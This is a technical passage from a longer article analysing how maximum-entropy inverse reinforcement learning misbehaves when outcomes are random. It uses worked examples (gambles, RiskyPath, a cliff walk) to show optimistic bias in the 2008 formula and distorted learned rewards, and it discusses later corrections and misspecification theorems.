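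For large stakes, a simpler pair of bounds is more informative. If the best outcome has value V_max and probability p, then log E[exp V] lies between V_max + log p and V_max. The upper bound holds because the average of exp V can't exceed its maximum, and the lower bound comes from dropping the other outcomes from the sum. For gamble A, the bounds are 2.307 and 3. The lower bound doesn't depend on how bad the other outcomes are, so making them worse can never push log E[exp V] below it.

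The gaps add up over several steps. Suppose that after any action, the risk-neutral values of the possible next states differ by at most w. Then with N steps left, the optimistic value of an action is between 0 and N · w²/8 higher than its risk-neutral value, because each backup adds at most w²/8 and passes on the excess from later steps, which the soft maximum over actions never enlarges. The log-odds between any two actions are therefore wrong by at most N · w²/8.

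Differences between the gaps of the available actions distort the agent's choice. If every action has the same gap, the policy is correct even though the posterior dynamics are wrong, as with the coin flip that adds +3 or −5 whatever the agent does. The distortion is greatest when the agent chooses between a risky action and a safe one.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, place the 2008 policy on a scale of attitudes to risk, set by a parameter η in the objective. Positive η penalises variance, negative η rewards it, and as η approaches zero the objective becomes risk-neutral with an entropy bonus. They prove that the policy obtained by conditioning on optimality is the limit as η falls to −1, the lower end of the range their theorem covers. Under these objectives, a gamble with payoff R is worth −(1/η) · log E[exp(−ηR)], which is the optimistic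 backup when η = −1.

On gamble A, this gives an acceptance rate of 1.3% at η = 1, 26.9% as η approaches 0, 83.9% at η = −½ and 90.9% at η = −1. Ito and Kashima also show that with deterministic transitions, the optimal policy is the same for every η. Data from a deterministic world therefore cannot be used to tell which attitude to risk a modeller has built in.

The scale of the rewards also matters. If we multiply all rewards by α, apply the optimistic backup and divide the result by α, gamble A is worth −0.22 at α = 0.1, 2.31 at α = 1 and 2.93 at α = 10, so its value climbs from the mean towards the best outcome as α increases. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) reports this effect in a working control algorithm that adjusts α as it runs. As the average cost falls, α rises and the method becomes more risk-seeking. If α is too high,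 the method can favour trajectories that the real system could not follow.

### RiskyPath

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the bias with a small problem called RiskyPath, which they simplified from an example in Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). The agent starts in state s₀. It can take a sure route through s₁ to the goal, s₂, or a shortcut that leads straight to the goal half the time and to a bad state, s₃, the other half. The goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100, so the shortcut has an expected reward of −49.5.

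Suppose first that the goal gives its reward only once and there is no penalty for time. The sure route has weight e, and the shortcut has weight ½e plus a negligible ½e⁻¹⁰⁰. The 2008 formula therefore gives the shortcut a probability of about one third. That is far too high for a route with an even chance of losing 100, although the sure route is still more likely.

The formula gives the shortcut the higher probability only if the shortcut's good outcome earns over log 2 (about 0.69) more reward than the sure route, because the fair coin halves that outcome's weight. If the extra step on the sure route reduces its reward by 1, the sure route has a total reward of 0 and a weight of 1. The shortcut still has weight ½e = 1.36, so the formula gives it a probability of 57.6%. The demonstrator would take it about 3 times in 10²². Changing the bad state's reward from −100 to −1,000,000 leaves the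 57.6% unchanged.

Gleave and Toyer's version has no step cost, but they remark that the formula would favour the risky path if the discount factor were small enough. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, so arriving early can be more valuable. Whether this advantage exceeds log 2 depends on when the goal's reward counts and on whether the goal gives it once or on every remaining step.

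| When the goal's reward counts | Goal pays once | Goal pays on every step |
|---|---|---|
| On the step that reaches the goal | Saves 1 − γ: shortcut favoured if γ < 0.31 | Saves 1: shortcut favoured for every γ |
| One step later, when the agent acts in the goal state | Saves γ − γ²: never favoured | Saves γ: favoured only if γ > 0.69 |

The remark is right if the reward counts when the agent arrives at the goal. This fits the primer's general definition of return, where a step's reward can depend on the state the agent reaches. But the remark is about the trajectory formula, whose rewards depend only on the current state and action, so the goal's reward counts one step later. A one-off reward can then save at most a quarter of a unit, and a repeated one requires a large discount factor, not a small one. The log 2 condition is therefore safer to rely on than the remark.

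*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks for methods that learn from people, includes a version of RiskyPath with a horizon of five steps. The goal and the bad state are both absorbing, so the agent stays in whichever one it reaches and collects the same reward on every remaining step. The shortcut therefore gains one extra step at the goal, worth 1, which exceeds the log 2 threshold without any step cost or discounting.

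In the full specification, the 2008 formula gives the shortcut about 69%. This is higher than 57.6% mainly because two actions in the goal state do the same thing. The formula counts each sequence of actions as a separate trajectory, so reaching the goal a step earlier also increases the number of trajectories. This calculation uses s₂ and s₃ as the shortcut's outcomes, as in the main text of *DERAIL*. The appendix lists them as s₁ and s₂, which is evidently a mistake because the agent could then never reach the bad state.

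### The cliff path

RiskyPath has a single random step. When a danger recurs, the formula applies a penalty at each step, but the penalty depends only on the probability of escaping the danger.

Suppose the demonstrator can walk five steps along a cliff edge or take a safe detour with a total reward of −7. Each step along the cliff has a reward of −1 and a 10% risk of falling. A fall ends the walk and adds a further reward of −100. The demonstrator has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completing the cliff route and a 41% chance of falling. Counting the steps taken before a fall, the cliff route has an expected reward of −45.0, so the demonstrator would choose it about 3 times in 10¹⁷.

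In the 2008 distribution, reaching the end of the cliff route has weight 0.59 · e⁻⁵, and the detour has weight e⁻⁷. Falls add almost nothing because each has a factor of e⁻¹⁰⁰. The odds in favour of the cliff are therefore 0.59 · e² = 4.36 to 1, so the formula predicts that the walker takes it 81.4% of the time. The formula in effect adds −log 0.9, or 0.105, to the penalty of 1 for each step along the edge, so the whole route counts as a penalty of 5.53, compared with 7 for the detour. The posterior dynamics also imply that walkers on the cliff practically never fall.

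A worse fall hardly changes the prediction.

| Cost of a fall | Expected reward of the cliff route | Demonstrator takes the cliff | 2008 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.2 | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| 100 | −45.0 | 3 in 10¹⁷ | 81.4% |
| 1,000,000 | about −410,000 | effectively never | 81.4% |

Between the first row and the last, the formula's figure changes by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A higher chance of falling changes it more. With a 20% risk on each step, the formula gives the cliff route a probability of 70.8%, and with a 30% risk, 55.4%. The detour becomes the more probable choice only when the risk passes 33% per step, when a walker on the cliff has less than a 14% chance of reaching the other end.

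## What happens to the learned reward

Given the true rewards, the 2008 distribution predicts too much gambling. When a learner instead fits the distribution to observed behaviour, the error appears in the learned rewards. Its direction depends on whether the learner maximises the 2008 paper's likelihood or runs the algorithm meant to maximise it, because the two disagree when outcomes are random. On the same data, maximising the likelihood makes losing look almost harmless, while the algorithm makes it look worse with every iteration.

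### Two gambles with the same prizes

We cannot infer the rewards for winning and losing from gamble A alone, because the demonstrator's acceptance rate depends only on their average. Gamble B removes this ambiguity by offering the same prizes at different odds, with a 90% chance of winning. Its expected reward is 2.2, and the demonstrator accepts it with probability σ(2.2) = 90.0%.

If x is the reward for winning and y is the reward for losing, the two acceptance rates give the equations 0.5x + 0.5y = −1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 2.2, whose only solution is x = 3 and y = −5. A learner with the right model of the demonstrator therefore has enough information to recover both rewards.

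Suppose the demonstrator faces A and B equally often. The learner has unlimited data and is given the odds of both gambles and the value of declining, which is 0. Its data are as follows.

| | Decline | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 36.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gamble B | 5.0% | 40.5% | 4.5% |
| Total | 41.5% | 47.2% | 11.2% |

### Fitting the exact likelihood

Ziebart and colleagues choose the reward weights that give the demonstrated trajectories the highest probability. As in the deterministic case, this means matching the demonstrated feature totals. Here the features are winning and losing, so the model has to reproduce their demonstrated rates of 47.2% and 11.2%.

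The demonstrator doesn't choose which gamble it faces, so each gamble gets its own normalising constant. With X = eˣ and Y = eʸ, these are

Z_A = 1 + 0.5X + 0.5Y

Z_B = 1 + 0.9X + 0.1Y

and the matching conditions are

½ · (0.5X/Z_A + 0.9X/Z_B) = 0.4723

½ · (0.5Y/Z_A + 0.1Y/Z_B) = 0.1122

The solution is X = 1.655 and Y = 0.863, which gives rewards of 0.50 for winning and −0.15 for losing. It is the only solution because this log-likelihood is strictly concave in x and y.

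The loss of 5 has almost disappeared, while the win has shrunk much less. The ratio between the two determines which gambles a planner accepts. A planner that maximises expected reward with the true values accepts a gamble between these outcomes when the chance of winning is above 5/8, or 62.5%. With the learned values, the threshold falls to 0.147/(0.147 + 0.504), or about 23%. The planner would then accept gamble A, whose true expected reward is −1, and also a gamble with a 25% chance of winning, whose true expected reward is −3.

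The fitted model also predicts the demonstrator's choices badly. It gives acceptance rates of 55.7% for A and 61.2% for B, but the true rates are 26.9% and 90.0%. Only the average of the two is right. A learner would notice the problem by comparing predicted and observed choices for each gamble, but not by looking only at the matched totals.

### Why losses look harmless

The reason is easiest to see with gamble A alone. Under Equation 4, the odds of winning against losing are the true odds multiplied by exp(x − y). The demonstrator can't influence the coin, so it wins and loses equally often, and the model can match those frequencies only if x equals y. The ratio of wins to declines then gives 0.5X = 13.4/73.1, so X = e⁻¹. The learned reward is therefore −1 for both winning and losing.

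The same happens with any single gamble. If its expected reward is μ, an outcome with probability p occurs p · exp(μ) times as often as declining, while the model sets this ratio to p · exp(that outcome's reward). Fitting the model therefore gives every outcome the reward μ. From gamble B alone, the learned reward would be 2.2 for both winning and losing.

The demonstrator loses exactly as often as anyone would by chance, but in this model an agent that disliked losing would lose less often. The learner therefore infers from ordinary bad luck that the demonstrator doesn't mind losing.

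With both gambles in the data, the learner has to compromise between the −1 that fits A and the 2.2 that fits B. About 86% of the wins come from B, which raises the reward for winning, and about 60% of the losses come from A, which lowers the reward for losing. This imbalance is the only source of the small remaining difference between 0.50 and −0.15.

The learner has to compromise because the two gambles share their rewards. If it could attach a separate reward to accepting each gamble, it would find the correct expected rewards, −1 for A and 2.2 for B, and the model would fit perfectly. More generally, setting the reward for each action to log π(a|s), where π is the demonstrator's policy, turns Equation 4 into the true trajectory distribution, with a normalising constant of 1. For this kind of demonstrator, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s) under the risk-neutral backup. For any policy, the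 expected total of these rewards over a trajectory is the policy's expected true reward minus V(s₀), which does not depend on the policy. These rewards therefore rank all policies correctly, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same.

But a learner can't use a reward of −1 for accepting gamble A to value a gamble at 70%. To value new odds, it needs rewards for the outcomes themselves, such as the state rewards in the 2008 paper, and these are the rewards that the exact likelihood distorts.

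The distortion also depends on how noisy the demonstrator is. In the next table, all the true rewards are multiplied by a factor, which has the same effect as dividing the noise by that factor. The true threshold is 62.5% in every row.

| Factor | True rewards | Learned rewards | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | +1.5, −2.5 | 0.36, −0.02 | 5% |
| 1 | +3, −5 | 0.50, −0.15 | 23% |
| 2 | +6, −10 | 0.44, −0.58 | 57% |
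| No noise | – | 0.28, −1.16 | 81% |

A demonstrator without noise always declines A and accepts B. Any threshold between 50% and 90% is consistent with those choices, so 81% is a valid, if cautious, answer. Predictions from known rewards get worse as the demonstrator becomes more expert, but inference improves here because an expert's choices differ more sharply between the two gambles. For the standard demonstrator, the exact likelihood makes the learned reward too favourable to gambling, but this doesn't hold in general.

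### Algorithm 1

To compute the gradient, Ziebart and colleagues need the expected number of visits to each state under Equation 4. Their Algorithm 1 first runs the optimistic backup to get action probabilities. It then moves forward from the initial state, multiplying action probabilities by transition probabilities and adding up the visits.

The forward pass uses the true transition probabilities. Under Equation 4, it should use the posterior dynamics. With random transitions, Algorithm 1 therefore calculates the visits of an agent that values gambles optimistically and then meets ordinary luck. (The forward step as printed in 2008 has its state indices in the wrong order. The calculation below uses the order in a revision from 2010.)

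On the two gambles, this policy accepts A with odds of 0.5X + 0.5Y to 1, and B with odds of 0.9X + 0.1Y to 1. Luck is now ordinary, so the win and loss totals match only if both acceptance rates are exactly right. That requires

0.5X + 0.5Y = e⁻¹ = 0.368

0.9X + 0.1Y = e²·² = 9.025

The solution is X = 11.19 and Y = −10.45. Y is an exponential and can't be negative, so no finite rewards match the data.

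No choice of rewards can reproduce the demonstrator's odds of accepting in both A and B. The method's odds are an average of X and Y weighted by their probabilities, and moving from A to B increases the weight on X from 0.5 to 0.9. The odds for B can therefore be at most 1.8 times the odds for A, while the demonstrator's odds differ by a factor of e³·², or about 25.

The algorithm nevertheless keeps adjusting the rewards. The estimated reward for winning settles near 1.06, where the model's wins match the demonstrated 47.2%. But even when the estimated reward for losing is already very low, the model's policy loses 18.4% of the time, against 11.2% in the data, so the update lowers that estimate further. This has almost no effect on the policy, because making a bad outcome worse barely changes the result of the optimistic backup. The estimate therefore keeps falling by about 0.07 times the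 step size on every iteration, without end.

| | Win | Loss | Accepts A | Accepts B | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3 | −5 | 26.9% | 90.0% | 62.5% |
| Exact likelihood | 0.50 | −0.15 | 55.7% | 61.2% | 23% |
| Algorithm 1 | 1.06 | falls without limit | 59.0% | 72.2% | rises towards 100% |

Once the loss estimate falls below −1.8, a planner using these rewards is more cautious than it should be. Once it falls below −9.5, the planner rejects gamble B, whose true value is 2.2. In practice, something like a limit on the number of steps or a penalty on large weights will stop the fall. Ziebart and colleagues used an update rule that they say has such a regularising effect. The final loss estimate then depends mostly on what stopped the fall.

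A match does exist when the stakes are very small. If all the true rewards are a tenth as large, +0.3 and −0.5, Algorithm 1 finds 0.29 and −0.74, which gives a threshold of 72%. The error must be in the same direction as before, because reproducing the demonstrator's choices requires the optimistic value of each gamble to equal its true expected value, and the optimistic value is never below the mean of the learned rewards. So whenever Algorithm 1 finds a match on one-step gambles like these, the learned rewards value each gamble at or below its true expected value.

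It is therefore fair to call the backup "optimistic", along with the reward learned from the standard demonstrator using the exact likelihood. Algorithm 1 uses the same backup but learns a pessimistic reward.

The update in Algorithm 1 also isn't the gradient of any function. If it were, the effect of y on the expected wins would equal the effect of x on the expected losses. In Algorithm 1, these effects are Y and X multiplied by the same positive number, so they differ unless winning and losing are worth the same. The algorithm therefore isn't maximising a likelihood or any other objective, and optimisation software that assumes a gradient may not work reliably with it.

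In a footnote, Ziebart and colleagues suggest removing the variance that random transitions add to the demonstrated feature totals. The learner would fit the model to the initial totals, run the resulting policy in the MDP, and use the outcome to improve the totals. They give no details, citing lack of space. The idea makes sense for small samples, where a demonstrator may have been luckier than expected. But if the learner simply replaces the totals with those of its own policy and refits with the exact likelihood, the two-gamble estimates get worse. After one round they are 0.36 for winning and 0.31 for losing, and after repeated rounds both are 0.34.

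### An exact algorithm and its tests

Snoswell and colleagues noticed that the published algorithms don't match Equation 4. They report that the 2008 algorithm and its 2010 revision compute the visit frequencies only approximately, that Ziebart confirmed this in correspondence, and that most implementations available online had copied the approximation.

Their proof uses a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published forward pass of the approximate algorithm then gives every state the same expected number of visits, whatever the rewards are. This is incorrect as a calculation of Equation 4, under which states with higher rewards should get more visits. But it matches how any real agent would behave in such a world, visiting all states equally often because its actions have no effect.

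Snoswell and colleagues propose a replacement that computes the frequencies exactly. A forward pass adds up the weights of all partial trajectories that reach a state, and a backward pass adds up the weights of all continuations from it. The probability of each transition at each time is the product of these two sums and the weight of the step that joins them, divided by the normalising constant. The exponentiated rewards weight the outcomes as well as the actions, so the result includes the posterior dynamics. The algorithm also handles demonstrations of different lengths. Padding the shorter ones with a dummy state makes the running time grow linearly instead of quadratically with the length of the longest demonstration.

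Being exact in this sense means maximising the likelihood from the two-gamble example, except that Snoswell and colleagues use a single normalising constant for all starting states. This lets the model change how often each gamble comes up. The learned reward is then 0.49 for winning and −0.10 for losing, with a threshold of 18%. On these data, the exact algorithm replaces a reward that is far too pessimistic with one that is far too optimistic.

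This outcome is consistent with their KL-divergence justification of the model, which doesn't guarantee that the multipliers equal the rewards of an agent that can't control random outcomes. They note that a related method, relative entropy IRL, minimises the divergence from the transition probabilities combined with a baseline policy. If all trajectories have the same length, the 2008 model is the special case with a uniformly random baseline, and the same limitation applies to both methods.

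The exact algorithm nonetheless did better in the experiments. In one of them, Snoswell and colleagues used FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid of slippery ice and often slides in a direction it did not choose. They learned a reward from 50 demonstrations of an optimal policy, and repeated this 50 times. To score each learned reward, they took the policy that is optimal for it and calculated how far its state values, under the true reward, fell below those of the truly optimal policy. The sum of these differences over all states is the "inverse learning error", which is zero for a perfect result.

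| Algorithm | Inverse learning error | Log-likelihood of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 7.8 |
| 2008 | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31.2 |
| 2010 revision | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33.0 |

The exact algorithm's error is more than ten times smaller. The log-likelihoods add little to this, since only the exact algorithm maximises them. The demonstrations also came from a policy without noise. That was the favourable case in the two-gamble example, where the exact likelihood led to the right decision on both gambles. FrozenLake therefore gives little idea of how the exact algorithm would do with noisy demonstrators.

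Another FrozenLake result shows how bad luck affects the learned reward. As the number of demonstrations grew, the exact algorithm's error levelled off above zero. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to failed episodes, since even the optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When they removed the failed episodes from the data, the error dropped to 0.0 ± 0.0. This matches the prediction from the analysis of losses that unavoidable failures look like ones the demonstrator did not mind.

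Removing failed demonstrations is not a general fix. In the two-gamble example, deleting every loss from the data would send the exact estimate of the reward for losing to minus infinity, because the learner would have no examples of losing. A planner using that reward would refuse every gamble. Such an extreme reward still works in FrozenLake because the best policy there is the one most likely to reach the goal, but it would fail in a task that requires weighing a risk against a benefit.

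Snoswell and colleagues also applied the algorithms to taxi routes in Porto, Portugal. From a dataset of over 1.7 million GPS traces, they kept 19,359 trips on a network of 292,604 road segments, trained on 70% of them and tested on the rest. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm did about as badly as randomly chosen weights and much worse than predicting the shortest route. Compared with the shortest-route prediction, its share of distance matched was about 10 times smaller, and its distance between feature totals was about 1,000 times larger.

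The Porto road network was deterministic, so the posterior and true transition probabilities were identical, and the 2008 algorithm's failure there must have another cause. Perhaps it is the way the algorithm treats the ends of trips or trips of different lengths. The same cause may account for part of the gap on FrozenLake, where the algorithm's error was 634.0 in all 50 repeats. That looks more like a procedure failing the same way each time than a bias that depends on the data. The Porto result doesn't contradict the good results from Pittsburgh, because Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fixed class of reasonable routes there.

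### What can be guaranteed when the model is wrong

The two-gamble estimates are an example of a more general problem, in which a learner interprets behaviour through a model that the demonstrator does not follow. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when a learner can safely do this. They treat a model of behaviour as a function from rewards to policies. One function maps the demonstrator's true reward to its policy. The learner assumes another function and, with unlimited data, finds a reward that this function maps to the same policy. The learner's model is robust to the demonstrator's if every reward the learner might find this way ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A weaker version of robustness requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

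Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward. Fitting the exact likelihood to gamble A alone made such a redistribution, replacing +3 and −5 with −1 and −1.

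They study three standard models, and none of them tolerates much.

| Learner's model | Deviations that leave the ranking of policies correct | Deviations that leave the optimal policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator is exactly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational: action probabilities depend on the value of acting optimally afterwards | Wrong noise level | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most probable and every action has some probability |
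| Maximum causal entropy (2010) | Wrong noise level | Some others, with no simple description |

The demonstrator in the gambles follows both noisy models, which agree when there is only one decision. An agent that behaved as the 2008 formula predicts would accept gamble A 90.9% of the time although declining is better, so it would fall outside even the widest tolerance here. A learner that assumed either noisy model would conclude from its choices that gamble A is worth accepting.

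The 2008 method faces the reverse case, where the learner uses the 2008 formula on an ordinary demonstrator. Skalse and Abate do not analyse that formula, but a result in their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applies to its policy. They prove that when two models can produce the same set of policies, robustness holds in both directions or in neither. The 2008 and causal models can each produce any policy that gives every action some probability, so if the causal learner has no guarantee against 2008 behaviour, the 2008 learner has none against causal behaviour.

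Gamble B on its own confirms this. Rewards of about 2.31 for winning and −30 for losing give an optimistic value of 2.2, so the 2008 policy accepts 90.0% of the time, the same rate as the demonstrator. But the gamble's expected reward under these values is about −0.9, so the learned rewards wrongly imply that it is not worth taking, and a planner maximising expected reward would refuse it.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large such errors can be. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank policies the same way, to 1. A distance of 0.5 means that the rewards are close to unrelated. They prove that if a model is insensitive to S'-redistribution, any error in the assumed transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance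 is below 0.5.

A small error in a gamble's assumed odds can give its expected reward the wrong sign. Suppose gamble A's coin really wins 51% of the time, but a learner with the causal model treats it as fair. The demonstrator's choices reflect an expected reward of −0.92, so the learner accepts any pair of rewards that adds up to −1.84. One such pair is +98.16 and −100. With the real coin, this pair makes the gamble worth +1.06 instead of −0.92.

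The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't show that such a pair is likely. Adding gamble B, with its odds known correctly, leaves only one solution, 2.98 and −4.82, and moves the planner's threshold from 62.5% to 61.8%. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples behind their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the learned rewards, which shrank as the models improved.

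The theorem about transition probabilities doesn't cover the 2008 formula directly, because the formula is very sensitive to S'-redistribution. Its predicted acceptance of gamble A falls from 90.9% to 26.9% when −1 and −1 replace +3 and −5. Restricting the rewards doesn't protect it either. With two shared rewards, the causal learner's problem has a unique and nearly correct answer even when the odds are slightly off. The exact 2008 likelihood also has a unique answer, but that answer is badly wrong even when the odds are exactly right. In Skalse and Abate's terms, the restriction has left the 2008 learner with data that no allowed reward could have produced under its model.

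Correcting the formula removes this error, but the learner can still infer the wrong reward if its model of how the person chooses is wrong in other ways. Skalse and Abate note that most work in the field assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator, while people are often sensitive to risk. A person who dislikes risk may decline gambles that are worth taking on average, and a learner with the causal model would attribute this to how much the person values the prizes. That model is robust only to a wrong noise level, so the learned reward is not guaranteed to rank policies as the person would.

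## Which uncertainty is being maximised

The principle of maximum entropy selects the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts. When outcomes are random, both the agent's actions and their results are uncertain. A modeller has to decide whether to count the uncertainty about results, and whether the optimisation is allowed to change their probabilities. The possible answers give four objectives, which all agree in a deterministic world with a known starting state. For gamble A, however, their acceptance rates range from 26.9% to 95.3%, even given the true rewards.

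### Splitting the entropy of a trajectory

The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy factors and transition factors, so its negative log is a sum:

−log P(trajectory) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Entropy is the average of −log P. Averaging both sides over the trajectories that the policy produces gives

H(trajectory) = Σₜ E[−log π(aₜ|sₜ)] + Σₜ E[−log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)]

The first sum is the causal entropy, the total uncertainty of the actions, each given only what the agent knew when it acted. The second is the transition entropy, the randomness the world adds. Gleave and Toyer derive the same split from the chain rule of entropy, with a discount factor on each term. The agent can't change T, but it can raise or lower the transition entropy through its choice of actions, because some actions have more random results than others.

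In gamble A, the demonstrator's choice has a causal entropy of 0.582. A fair coin flip has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693, but the flip happens only when the demonstrator accepts the gamble, which is 26.9% of the time, so the transition entropy is 0.186. The causal and transition entropies add up to 0.769, which is the entropy of the three trajectory probabilities.

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues took causal entropy from information theory, where researchers had used it to analyse communication channels with feedback. They contrasted it with conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the actions given the whole sequence of states, including those that come after each action. Knowing the later states cannot increase this uncertainty, so conditional entropy is never higher than causal entropy. In gamble A, conditional entropy is zero, because anyone who sees a win or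 a loss knows that the agent accepted.

### Four objectives

Each objective maximises some measure of uncertainty over the distributions that match the demonstrated feature averages. As in the deterministic derivation, attaching multipliers to the averages and treating those multipliers as reward weights turns this into maximising expected reward plus the uncertainty term. The table compares the results under the true rewards. Q is the distribution in which actions are uniformly random and outcomes follow the true transition probabilities.

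| Objective | Uncertainty term | Odds of outcomes | Value of what follows an action | Accepts gamble A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy, free odds | H(trajectory) | Free | log Σ exp V(s') | 95.3% |
| Joint entropy, fixed odds | H(trajectory) | Fixed at T | E[V(s')] + entropy of the outcome | 42.4% |
| Relative entropy, free odds | −KL(P‖Q) | Free, but departures from T are penalised | log E[exp V(s')] | 90.9% |
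| Causal entropy | Causal entropy | Fixed at T | E[V(s')] | 26.9% |

Maximising joint entropy with free odds applies the deterministic derivation unchanged to a random world. Every possible trajectory gets a weight of exp(total reward), however improbable it is. In gamble A, the weights are 1 for declining, 20.09 for winning and 0.007 for losing. These weights don't depend on the coin's odds, so the agent would accept just as often if the chance of winning were one in a million.

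When the odds are fixed, the search can change only the policy. By the chain rule, joint entropy is the sum of causal entropy and transition entropy. Adding it to the expected reward therefore gives the causal entropy objective with a bonus for each action equal to the entropy of its outcome. Accepting gamble A is then worth −1 + 0.693 = −0.307, and the agent accepts 42.4% of the time.

Snoswell and colleagues proved that maximising entropy relative to Q gives the 2008 distribution if the odds of random outcomes are free to vary. Q corresponds exactly to choosing actions uniformly at random only if every trajectory involves the same number of choices among the same number of actions. Otherwise, Q must be the product of the transition probabilities alone to give the 2008 distribution, because also multiplying by the probability of each randomly chosen action would penalise longer trajectories.

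When the transition probabilities are fixed, maximising causal entropy is equivalent to minimising relative entropy. If some policy can produce P, then P and Q contain the same transition factors, which cancel inside the KL divergence. Only the action probabilities remain, so −KL(P‖Q) equals the causal entropy minus a constant. The relative entropy objective that Ziebart and colleagues stated in 2009 therefore leads to the risk-neutral backup once the search must keep the transition probabilities fixed. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), the journal version of the method, describes the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In IRL, the agent's behaviour is unknown and the world's response is known, so there is no reason to let the search change the transition probabilities.

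### The policy closest to the 2008 distribution

A proof in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the same cancellation to show that the KL divergence from a policy's trajectories to a distribution of the 2008 form equals a constant minus the sum of the policy's expected reward and action entropy. The causal entropy policy is therefore the achievable behaviour closest to the 2008 distribution by this measure. The paper describes the 2008 form as the expert's trajectory distribution. No expert could produce that distribution when outcomes are random, but the proof still holds.

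On gamble A, even the closest policy has a divergence of 2.09 from the 2008 distribution. An agent that accepts 90.9% of the time and then faces a fair coin has a larger divergence, 3.01, because it loses often and the 2008 distribution gives losses almost no probability.

The same 2008 distribution can give either the right policy or the wrong one, depending on the direction in which the divergence is measured. The version in the proof averages over the trajectories that the policy produces, and minimising it gives the right policy. The reverse version averages over the trajectories of the 2008 distribution, most of which are wins. It is smallest for a policy that accepts 90.9% of the time, which is the policy Ziebart and colleagues read off their formula in 2008.

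*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the causal entropy objective can also be stated without entropy, as maximising expected reward with a limit on the expected KL divergence between the policy and uniformly random choice. For the demonstrator in gamble A, the limit is 0.11. The paper objects that this objective treats the noise in every state alike, although people may be more erratic in some situations than others, and proposes a weight for each state. This objection concerns how the objective models the agent, since the odds of the outcomes are already correct.

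### Two explanations for two different biases

Two common explanations of why maximum entropy goes wrong in random worlds are that it rewards noisy outcomes and that it lets the agent choose its outcomes at a penalty. These explanations concern different objectives, though they sound like the same bias. An objective rewards noise if it counts transition entropy, and it lets the agent choose outcomes if it leaves the transition probabilities free to vary.

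Some simple choices show how they differ. In one, the agent can take a sure 0 or roll a die whose six faces are all worth 0. In another, it must flip one of two fair coins, a steady one that gives −1 on either side or a risky one that gives +3 or −5. The last column uses the earlier lottery ticket, which gives +10 with probability 0.001 and −1 otherwise.

| Objective | Rolls the die | Flips the risky coin | Buys the ticket |
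|---|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy, free odds | 85.7% | 96.5% | 99.995% |
| Joint entropy, fixed odds | 85.7% | 50% | 27.3% |
| Relative entropy, free odds (2008) | 50% | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| Causal entropy | 50% | 50% | 27.1% |

With joint entropy, rolling the die earns a bonus of log 6, or 1.79, although the result makes no difference to the agent. The 2008 distribution gives no bonus, because the six faces each have weight 1/6 and these add up to the weight of the sure 0. An agent that could choose the face would gain nothing, since all the faces are worth the same.

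The two coins show the opposite pattern. They are equally random, so joint entropy with fixed odds gives them the same bonus and favours neither. The 2008 distribution strongly favours the risky coin because one of its sides is worth choosing.

The lottery ticket is the clearest evidence that a preference for noise can't explain the 2008 formula's behaviour. The ticket's result is almost certain, with an entropy of only 0.008, so a bonus for noise barely changes how often the demonstrator buys it, which is 27.1% of the time. Yet the 2008 formula predicts a rate of 95.7%.

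The joint entropy bonus also depends, oddly, on how finely the modeller describes the outcomes. If the model has a single state for "rolled the die", the bonus disappears. If it distinguishes a thousand equally likely resting positions, the bonus is 6.9 and the agent rolls 99.9% of the time. Under the 2008 distribution, dividing an outcome into several equally good ones also divides its probability, so the total weight stays the same.

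The stakes also affect the two biases differently. The bonus for noise is at most the log of the number of possible outcomes, whatever they are worth. If gamble A pays +10 or −12, joint entropy with fixed odds still predicts 42.4% acceptance, while the 2008 formula's prediction rises to 99.99%. If only the loss grows, joint entropy with fixed odds soon predicts that the agent will decline, but the 2008 prediction hardly changes.

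Learned rewards suffer less from the bonus too. Suppose a learner uses joint entropy with fixed odds on the earlier data from gambles A and B. Matching both acceptance rates requires

0.5x + 0.5y + 0.693 = −1

0.9x + 0.1y + 0.325 = 2.2

where 0.325 is the entropy of gamble B's outcome. The solution is 2.77 for winning and −6.15 for losing, compared with the true +3 and −5. A planner with these rewards accepts a gamble when the chance of winning is above 69%, instead of 62.5%. The exact 2008 likelihood put this threshold at 23%.

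### Which explanation the main sources give

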